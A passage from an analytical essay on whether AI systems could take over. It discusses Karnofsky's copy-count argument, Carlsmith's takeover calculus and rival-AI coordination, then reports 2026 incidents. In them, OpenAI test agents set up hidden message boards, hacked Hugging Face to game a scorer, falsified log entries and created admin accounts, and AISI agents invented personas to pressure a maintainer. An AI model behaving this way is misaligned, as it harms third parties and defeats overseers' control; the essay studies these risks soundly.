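Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing a human-level AI might need. He imagines that a system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing that trained the system could then run it for:

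10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

At about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year, 10^16 seconds of work is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies working for a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and would equal between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run about 317 million copies. If it took 100 days, they could run nearly 1.2 billion.

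The two inputs are very uncertain. If running a copy took ten times as much computing as assumed, the total would fall to about 32 million years of work. If training also took a tenth as much, the total would fall to about 3 million. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central estimates would give a higher total than his, because they have the system arriving later and needing much more computing to train.

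One reader checked the argument against language models, which are mostly trained on each piece of text once. By the reader's rule of thumb, a developer that spends as much on running a model as it spent on training it can generate about as much text as it trained the model on, to within a factor of ten. Suppose the training data contained 10 trillion words, and a worker thinks at 100 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The model's output would then match about 830,000 years of human work. That would be a large workforce, but Karnofsky's is nearly 400 times larger. The reader expected the number of copies to level off as developers ran short of new data, while each copy kept improving.

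Developers can also spend far more on running a system than on training it. Karnofsky expects the copies to pay for more computers by doing valuable work, and to find ways to run more copies on each computer. He thinks there could quickly be billions of them.

Known groups of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, were much smaller in 2026. In an August report on an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the research organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents. Karnofsky's population would be more than 250,000 times as large. METR's figure leaves out every other agent that OpenAI and its customers were running, so the total was certainly higher. But a fair comparison would count only all-round remote workers of the kind Karnofsky has in mind, and those agents were not yet at that level.

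### How copies might gain control

Hundreds of millions of copies would still be software on machines that people could switch off. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would therefore need a "headquarters" where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent property for them. They might break into a company's systems and make its servers appear to be doing ordinary work. If they already operated a country's drones, they might offer its government a deal. From a headquarters they could make money, recruit more people, design weapons and build robots.

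In his scenario, the AIs behave well for most of this time and let people make more of them, which people do because they profit from the AIs' work. Scattered incidents don't stop anyone from using AI. He compares this to the period before a revolution, when people who want to revolt avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a real chance.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that waiting is risky for a group of AIs, because people go on building other systems in the meantime, and the newer ones may have different goals and greater abilities. To prevent this, the group would have to stop people from building rivals, which it could hardly do without being noticed.

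Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few human-level AIs. He quotes Carl Shulman, who describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Karnofsky thinks it could be even more dangerous in some ways, because a single AI that escaped could rent or hack computers that no other AI was using.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison is helpful for thinking about hacking, fraud and persuasion, but it leaves out the AIs' main weakness, which is that, unlike people on another planet, they would run on computers that human police and armies could reach.

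Readers also disagreed about what the AIs would need after winning. One argued that AIs that killed everyone would have to run power stations, drive lorries, gather materials and replace broken robots. They guessed this would take many thousands of humanoid robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Another replied that AIs could live on existing chips and scrap for decades before having to make anything complicated. The first reader answered that even scavenging requires fuel, transport and spare robots, which together amount to the economy of a small city.

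This is a good reason to doubt that AIs could soon do without people, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could rule people, because AIs that controlled a government could order its citizens to keep the power stations running.

### AI and the five questions

The five questions used to compare the historical cases give mixed answers for AI.

At the start, AIs would have less hard power than almost any group that seized control in the past. The Mamluks had swords and Cortés had cannon, but a newly trained AI has only the access its developer gives it. Karnofsky, like Bales, expects people to give AIs more hard power, because companies and armies will find it useful to let them operate vehicles, robots and weapons.

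The capability gap would come partly from copying. A mamluk needed ten to fifteen years of training, and his knowledge was lost when he died. Once a developer has trained one AI, each new copy starts with everything it learned. AIs also don't age, so a population of copies could keep its best strategist for as long as it had working computers. If the AIs thought ten times as fast as people, as in Amodei's imagined country, they could do ten days' worth of their opponents' thinking in one day. But physical limits and other people would still affect how long manufacturing, experiments and deliveries took.

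Common training could help AIs coordinate. A mamluk trusted his comrades because he had grown up with them, but he still had to guess what each would do. A copy could predict the others' actions by considering what it would do itself. In the model of revolt by Gitmez and colleagues, people who stand to lose nearly the same amount by revolting either almost all revolt or almost all stay quiet. Copies would be even more alike, so they could go from complete obedience to complete revolt with little warning. Their similarity would also help their guards, since a flaw found in one copy would probably exist in all of them. Small differences in their instructions or situation could still make copies behave differently.

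AIs currently need people for almost everything physical, including making their chips, generating their electricity and replacing their broken parts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a war there could cut off much of the supply. In Saint-Domingue, the enslaved workers could live without the planters, whose wealth depended on their work. AIs are in a weaker position than those workers because they have never existed without people, who managed without AIs until recently. But people could find it very hard to switch AIs off if hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on them.

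AIs also start out under human law, as property. This makes them more like the mamluks, whose masters bought and trained them, than like the Spaniards, who came from outside any legal system their opponents knew. But mamluks gained their freedom when their training ended, while an AI normally remains its developer's property and cannot go to court. Sharing a legal system with humans may therefore do less to make AIs accept the existing order than it would if they had something to lose.

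### Whether rival AIs would unite

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies and governments would not protect people if AIs everywhere had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend only on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. Most of the disagreement about his essay is over whether AIs would cooperate with each other.

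Matthew Barnett thinks AIs probably won't suddenly become able to coordinate perfectly. In an outline he posted for comment, he argued that coordination is an ability that improves by degrees. If AIs get better at acting together, people should see power gradually concentrating in fewer hands and have time to respond. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only somewhat better than humans do. In his view, perfect coordination, if it ever came, would be a problem for whoever was in charge by then.

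He also doubts that copies would automatically be allies. Developers adapt the same basic model for different customers, which may give the resulting systems different aims. Even exact copies could want different things if their goals referred to themselves. For example, two copies that each wanted to increase their own bank balance would be competitors. Copies that reasoned the same way would also still need to pass on information and fit thousands of plans together without wasting effort.

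Barnett takes a shared grievance more seriously as a cause of unity. If the law excludes all AIs, they may have a common grievance against people, much as a ruler who threatens a whole regiment gives its members a reason to stick together. Barnett thinks people could prevent this by giving AIs legal rights. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent, and thought it might be considerably higher in the very long run.

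Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, thinks instead that history shows rivals can dominate outsiders while fighting each other. European powers often fought each other, yet they divided much of the world between them. In 1900, eight powers sent a joint force to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion, and two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other four years later. Kokotajlo imagines a Native American who expects the rules that keep peace among Europeans to protect his own nation too, and is disastrously wrong. AIs might likewise compete fiercely with each other and still agree to leave people out of any settlement they reach.

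European rivalry sometimes helped the weaker side. The rebels in Saint-Domingue gained arms and allies because France was at war with Spain and Britain. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France were both content with a buffer between their colonies. People could likewise benefit from rivalry between AIs, but they would need something to offer one side. Kokotajlo expects people to have less and less to offer, because AIs would grow stronger and people would become a burden to their allies. He also warns that AIs might find it easier to win human support with false promises than with honest ones.

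He adds that AIs would not need superhuman coordination. People with ordinary abilities have organised many successful coups, and he thinks AIs that coordinated no better than people would probably attempt one if they were likely to win. This is persuasive for copies working inside one company, which would resemble officers in the same army, but less so for systems from rival developers. Officers who plan a coup know each other and serve under the same command, whereas the armies of different countries almost never join to overthrow all their governments at once.

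Another objection is that whatever allowed AIs to trust each other might also allow people to monitor them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could coordinate simply by opening email accounts. A commenter asked what would stop a person from writing to them while pretending to be an AI, or an overseer from reading the messages. If AIs could check each other's loyalty by inspecting code, developers could probably use the same method to find AIs that were disloyal to them. The commenter thought it unrealistic to assume that AIs would cooperate easily while humans struggled to control them. This seems right for fairly simple systems, but AIs might eventually understand each other's workings much better than people could.

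Barnett's point about gradual improvement also offers limited reassurance, because an ability can grow steadily while the behaviour that depends on it changes suddenly. In Kuran's model, a small shift in one person's willingness to protest can lead a whole town to protest. A group of AIs might likewise get slightly better at coordinating every month without doing anything unusual, then revolt once each expected enough others to join. People could see the danger growing by measuring how well AIs worked together, but if they waited for small revolts, they might see none before a large one.

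People might also see a warning and not act. Barnett's critics cited climate change and the early spread of COVID-19, where governments responded slowly or badly to visible harm. One commenter, however, expected people to unite against an AI takeover more readily than they take sides in a civil war, because almost everyone would lose from a takeover.

### When an AI would have reason to try

Karnofsky asks only whether AIs could win. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) examines how the answer affects whether they would try. Carlsmith says an AI must meet several conditions before it would rationally attempt a takeover. It must be able to make and carry out plans, consider plans that involve taking over, and care about results in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. For example, an AI that only wants to fetch coffee within five minutes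 gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

If an AI meets these conditions, its choice depends on five things: how likely a takeover is to succeed, how much it would value the result, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option. One way to combine them is to say that it will try if:

p(T − K) + (1 − p)F > V

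Here p is the AI's chance of success, T is the value of success, K is the value it loses by doing things it dislikes, F is the value of the outcome if it fails, and V is the value of its best peaceful option.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and the AI has no dislike of lying or violence. If its peaceful option is worth 0.9, it will try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If the peaceful option is worth only 0.3, a chance just above 30 per cent is enough. Now suppose the peaceful option is worth 0.9 and the AI dislikes deceiving people enough that having to do it makes success worth 0.2 less. Even certain success would then be worth only 0.8, so it won't try.

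Many well-known arguments skip this calculation because they assume an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. If p is close to 1, failure hardly matters. Because the AI has many routes to choose from, it can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it dislikes. It then needs only a slight preference for being in charge. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. If the takeover had even a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, leaving the world alone would look much more attractive.

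The type of takeover also matters. An AI might want to control a flourishing world but not one it had to ruin in a nuclear war.

Carlsmith thinks people have paid too little attention to cases where several AIs would have to cooperate. An AI that needs partners with different goals can expect a smaller share of the result. If controlling everything is worth 1 to an AI, and ten partners divided everything equally and valued their shares in proportion to size, success would be worth only 0.1 to each. None would join if it could get 0.3 peacefully, even if victory were certain. Copies that all want the same thing for the world would not have to divide anything, so success would still be worth 1 to each. The large population of copies in Karnofsky's argument is therefore most dangerous when the copies share a goal that isn't about themselves. Even so, Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing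 a single AI from becoming able to take over than about preventing a group of different AIs from becoming able to do so together.

Barnett replied to Carlsmith that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth the trouble. As people become weaker, they become less of a threat, so an AI gains less by defeating them. But people who could still build new AIs would remain a threat, because one of those AIs might be a serious rival.

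In the same discussion, Kokotajlo objected that AIs might take control without breaking any law. He imagined AIs bribing politicians to legalise the heat pollution from factories that spread across the ocean floor until the sea boiled. Barnett replied that he would call this violent and unlawful, unless bribery was widely accepted as legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. He accepted that his argument did not cover people giving up control peacefully and willingly.

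Carlsmith's framework is most useful for AIs that are capable enough to be dangerous but not strong enough to be sure of winning. He thinks such AIs could help people make later, more powerful ones safe. Developers can influence several factors in the framework by restricting AIs' access so that a takeover is less likely to succeed, making peaceful work more rewarding, and training AIs to dislike deception. Each of these measures would become less effective as takeover became easier, so AIs' access matters as well as their capability.

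### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it can change in the world. Like Grace, who compares a Stone Age genius with an average modern American, they argue that human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. A system that answers customers' questions might be able to write dangerous software, but it has little power if it can only read a list of orders.

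According to the essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a more capable AI system becomes more powerful depends on institutions, incentives and rules. People who fear superintelligence tend to treat that step as inevitable, so they concentrate on how to keep control of such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its task requires). They also warn against trying to keep AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

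Karnofsky's calculation gives the number of AI workers, but not how many of them would control a bank account, a laboratory or a drone. Ten million copies that each draft documents for a human manager may have less power than a single copy that runs an electricity grid.

The distinction is harder to maintain for some capabilities. A system that is good at hacking can gain access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A persuasive system may get someone who already has access to act on its behalf. Institutions can restrict what an AI is allowed to do, but the restrictions work only if the AI can't use its skills to get around them.

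Competition may also weaken the limits on AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes the view that the pursuit of profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will overcome obstacles to using AI. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would leave less time for safety research and encourage developers to loosen restraints. They doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep saying that a race is under way.

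Karnofsky, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AIs to become powerful mainly because people put them to work throughout the economy. He thinks people will do this by default, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do it slowly and with safeguards. The strength of those safeguards would matter less if AIs quickly became far more capable.

### How fast the gap could widen

Karnofsky's AIs have roughly human abilities, but they might not stay at that level. Evolution did not produce the best possible mind in humans, and developers have no obvious reason to stop at human ability. Rendall and colleagues say that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Nobody knows whether such a wide gap is possible, or how much it would help an AI win a conflict.

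The speed depends largely on how far AIs can take over the work of improving AI. Better systems could write better software, design better chips and help manufacture them, and each improvement could speed up the next. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, though nobody has experienced such a situation.

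The paper also gives reasons for doubt, including that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much. It recommends the philosopher David Thorstad's work as some of the strongest on the sceptical side. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find and that progress runs into bottlenecks.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI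 just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

A small independent test was less encouraging for the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they suggest that AIs could already do much of the practical work while still having trouble judging what was worth doing or whether an answer was good enough.

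Even a large share of the work may speed up research only slightly. Suppose that AIs did 26 per cent of it instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before. Research would then be faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

If the AIs' share rose to 90 per cent, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it would be a hundred times as fast. Progress could therefore stay fairly ordinary until AIs were doing nearly all the work, and then speed up sharply. It would stay slow if the last few per cent proved very hard to automate, or if experiments had to wait for scarce chips. The calculation is only rough, because people and AIs work at the same time, and an AI that leads a project doesn't necessarily do all of it.

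The evidence from 2026 makes an acceleration in research look more plausible than it did when Karnofsky wrote, but it doesn't show that the acceleration must be explosive. A sixfold or tenfold increase in pace would still matter a great deal for takeover, because governments, courts and armies working at their usual speed would be responding to systems that had changed several times since they began discussing them.

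### Differences of degree and of kind

Most differences between AI and the human cases are differences of degree. Tasmania's settlers also outnumbered the people they displaced, though this took years rather than the days AI copies might need. The Mamluks gained trust and solidarity from a common training. Cortés began without enough force and relied on local allies. Churches and states keep their aims after their founders die, though those aims tend to change as new people join. AIs might go much further than any human group in each respect, and a large enough difference could decide the outcome, but the human cases still give some idea of what to expect.

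Exact copying is one of three possible differences between AIs and human groups that, if real, could be differences in kind rather than degree. No human army has had soldiers who shared every skill and aim, and whose number was limited only by the supply of equipment. But developers now adapt systems for different purposes, and nobody knows whether large groups of copies would keep the same aims over long periods.

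People might also never be able to catch up with the AIs. By contrast, the Incas captured horses and made prisoners produce gunpowder, and Indian soldiers learned to use British artillery. Kokotajlo invented an island called Atlantis to show what might happen to people who can't catch up. Its people have the technology of ancient Greece when Europeans arrive in 1500, and its cliffs keep out anyone they don't invite. They hire Europeans as servants and craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to understand European ideas. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them by a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The islanders chose every step, but Kokotajlo thinks they would lose control long before then.

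The story shows that a group can invite in the people who later displace it, and that starting with legal authority may not be enough to keep power. The plot depends on a rule that stops the islanders from learning, which no real society has followed so completely. With AI, the limits of the human brain would restrict what people could learn. They could still use AIs to help them understand and check other AIs, unless they had none they could trust.

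The strongest reason to think an AI takeover would differ in kind from human ones is that AIs might not need people. The British needed Indian soldiers and taxpayers, and Saint-Domingue's planters needed enslaved workers. Tasmania's inland settlers needed only land from the people they displaced, but they depended on convicts to look after their sheep, merchants in Britain to buy the wool, and a government to protect them. Those people could have restrained the settlers, and a few of them tried. AIs that could mine, manufacture, generate power and repair themselves would not need any human being, so the people they harmed could not appeal to others whose help the AIs still needed.

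Such AIs could harm people without wanting to. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, though its engineers have nothing against ants. What happened to people would depend on whether the AIs cared about them or whether other AIs were willing to protect them. The human cases cannot show how well those protections would work alone, because the rulers in every case still needed some other people.

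The first two differences already exist to some extent, since developers copy their systems and few people can follow everything those systems do. Complete independence from people does not exist yet. It would require robots that could build other robots and run the mines, chip factories and power stations that both they and the AIs relied on. Until then, any AIs that took control would have to keep a large number of people alive and working, and those people could refuse to work.

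## AI agents acting together in the incidents and tests of 2026

Until July 2026, there was little direct evidence on whether AI systems would work together on something people had not asked for. That month, hundreds of OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found one another and attacked another company together. Later in July, agents in British government tests tried to deceive people on the open internet, and some used what earlier agents had left behind.

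### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent has to break into software through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later studied what happened, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some discovered they could leave each other messages in one of OpenAI's internal systems. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

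The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they ran commands on 41 of them, gained access to limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

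The share of agents that joined depends on which ones are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 per cent of them used the board. But METR counted 533 agents as already active on the board when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of those took part.

Most of the agents on the board were probably stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes agents that had mostly run out of permitted options and were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents with tasks they could solve might have responded differently to the same invitation.

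### What the agents were after

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR, which had access to the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their flags would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating.

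The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but they suggest that the July account was incomplete but not baseless.

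Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

### How they organised themselves

No human assigned the agents their roles in the attack. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of another that had the same task, then began dividing up the work of fooling the scorer. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

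The agents also developed rules. An agent could ask the others to wait while it finished something, or veto a plan. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

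The rules often failed. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer tried to delay an experiment that would almost certainly have made it fail its own task. After another agent told it that the results would save hundreds of others, it decided to go ahead as promised, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

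Human groups often struggle to find people who will take a risk for everyone else. The agents may have found it easier because many of the volunteers had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have and believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Like an officer with almost nothing to lose from a failed coup, they had reason to join even if success was unlikely. Nobody was threatening to punish the agents either, so the incident hardly tested whether AI systems could overcome the fear that keeps officers from joining coups.

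Training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and believes this training led to the unauthorised communication. The Mamluks' masters similarly trained them to fight together, but could not ensure that they would do so only under orders.

### How people found out and stopped it

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test, but advised there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected system. The rebuild wiped the board that agents were then using, but the people leading the response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new board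 by the end of 8 July.

The attack on Hugging Face slowed before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. Some agents that lost access decided to wait for it to return, apparently mistaking the lockout for a technical fault.

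Meanwhile, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers, using material that earlier agents had left behind. An alert that day led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face. They stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

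OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this is not a fair test of how well the system would catch something new.

The evidence about what the agents did is unusually detailed but has weaknesses. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and found that it made mistakes and tended to accept the agents' own view of events. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small tests. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of why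 particular agents acted as they did.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a smaller case in its own work. It had given seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

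In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainer decides which changes to accept, so the agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent persistently acting in a potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being told to.

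Agents in separate runs also helped each other. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. They were much less organised than the agents at OpenAI, but their actions show that agents can build on each other's unsanctioned work without direct contact.

AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without breaking the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour.

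### Cooperation games between language models

Nobody controlled what the agents gained by cooperating in the July incidents, but researchers can do so in an experiment. Elif Akata, Lion Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play two-player games with each other, usually for ten rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, but if its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even when the partner cooperated in every later round.

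GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes, the game Singh uses to explain coups. Over several rounds, both players can do well by taking turns getting the outcome they prefer. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even when its partner took turns. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move before making its own.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) studied larger groups, of 24 to 200 agents, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each round, two agents each picked a name from the same list and were rewarded if they matched and penalized if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent games and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, the whole population came to use the same name, a focal point that no leader had chosen. The researchers then added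 agents that always insisted on a different name. When there were enough of these agents, they could get all the others to switch to it.

The naming game is easier than the battle of the sexes because the agents do equally well whichever name they agree on. Similarly, the agents on OpenAI's message board did not have to decide who would benefit from a trick that fooled the scorer, since a trick that worked for one could work for the rest. GPT-4 is far less capable than the models of 2026, so its failure to take turns is weak evidence about what current models would do. But success in the naming game, or on OpenAI's board, does not show that agents could agree on how to divide something when more for one means less for the others.

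### How far this supports fears of a takeover

The July incident makes it harder to argue that AI systems are safe because they cannot organise. Hundreds of agents joined in pursuing a goal that no human had given them, divided up the work and broke into a real company within three days of setting up their board. They did this despite frequent mistakes and quarrels, which fits Kokotajlo's view that AIs would not need superhuman coordination to act together. The incident also weakens Barnett's hope that people would see coordination improving and respond in time, because OpenAI's staff saw some of the signs weeks earlier and did not understand them.

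The incident is much weaker evidence that AIs in general would unite against people. Nearly all the agents were copies of one company's model, working on the same kind of task, so we can infer little from it about whether systems from rival developers would cooperate. The agents also had no gains to divide, so Carlsmith's point that partners with different goals would each expect only a share of the result did not apply to them, though it could matter a great deal in a takeover.

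The company and institute findings do not show any agent seeking lasting rule over people. The agents were trying to pass tests. Some of OpenAI's agents began gathering logins and access that might be useful to the group later, even when these did not help with their own tasks. This is the closest they came to seeking power for its own sake, but the group sought it mainly to beat the scorer.

None of the agents could use physical force, so although they could copy data and damage computer systems, they could not stop anyone from entering a data centre. They also ran on computers that OpenAI or AISI controlled, so people could switch them off. But OpenAI took 11 days from the new board's appearance to notice the activity that led it to stop its model, and an off switch gives much less protection against agents that need only a few hours to finish what they are doing.

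### What would be stronger evidence

METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine this and whether particular training caused the behaviour. Answering both questions would help show whether the attack came from a narrow habit of cheating on tests or from a broader willingness to join whatever other agents were doing.

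Researchers could also recreate the message board in a sealed environment and change one condition at a time. They could give agents tasks they could solve, so that joining the group would risk a success they could otherwise expect. They could offer a prize that only some agents could have, mix models from rival developers, or provide an easy way to report the plan to a person. If most agents still joined, Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would work together against people would look much more plausible. It would be even more worrying if agents cooperated to avoid being shut down, or kept pursuing a common aim after their tasks had ended.

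The more optimistic view would gain support if agents stopped cooperating once they had something to lose or to divide, or if some of them reliably warned people. OpenAI has published one encouraging result of this general kind. It found in a new test that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But a model that behaves well alone might still follow hundreds of others, so it would be more informative to repeat the comparison on a board where other agents had already begun an attack.

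Good behaviour in such experiments would be weaker evidence if the agents could tell they were being tested. AISI has not established when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional. If an agent thought the maintainer was imaginary, it might have behaved better towards someone it knew was real. An agent might also behave better on a message board it recognised as staged than on a real one.

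## What base rates of violent seizure of power can show

The incidents of 2026 are too few to show how often AI systems would try to take control or how often they would succeed, but people have tried to seize power often enough for scholars to count the attempts. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class, a set of past events that a forecaster considers similar enough to a future event to help predict it. For example, an insurer sets a new driver's premium using the accident records of other drivers of the same age. No past events resemble an AI takeover that closely, and forecasters who choose different reference classes can reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

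### Coups since 1950

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of those attempts succeeded. Africa and the Americas had more than two-thirds of the attempts, and Europe had 12.

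Even a count of events as visible as coups depends heavily on definitions. Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists, checked 1,259 alleged coups against news archives and other records, and rejected about 810. The rejected cases included 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had openly moved to take power, and 153 that were fighting by rebels.

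Coups became rarer after the 1960s. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, uses a later version of the same data and finds 18 attempts in 1966, more than in any other year. By the end of 2023, the total number of attempts had grown only to 491, of which 245 succeeded.

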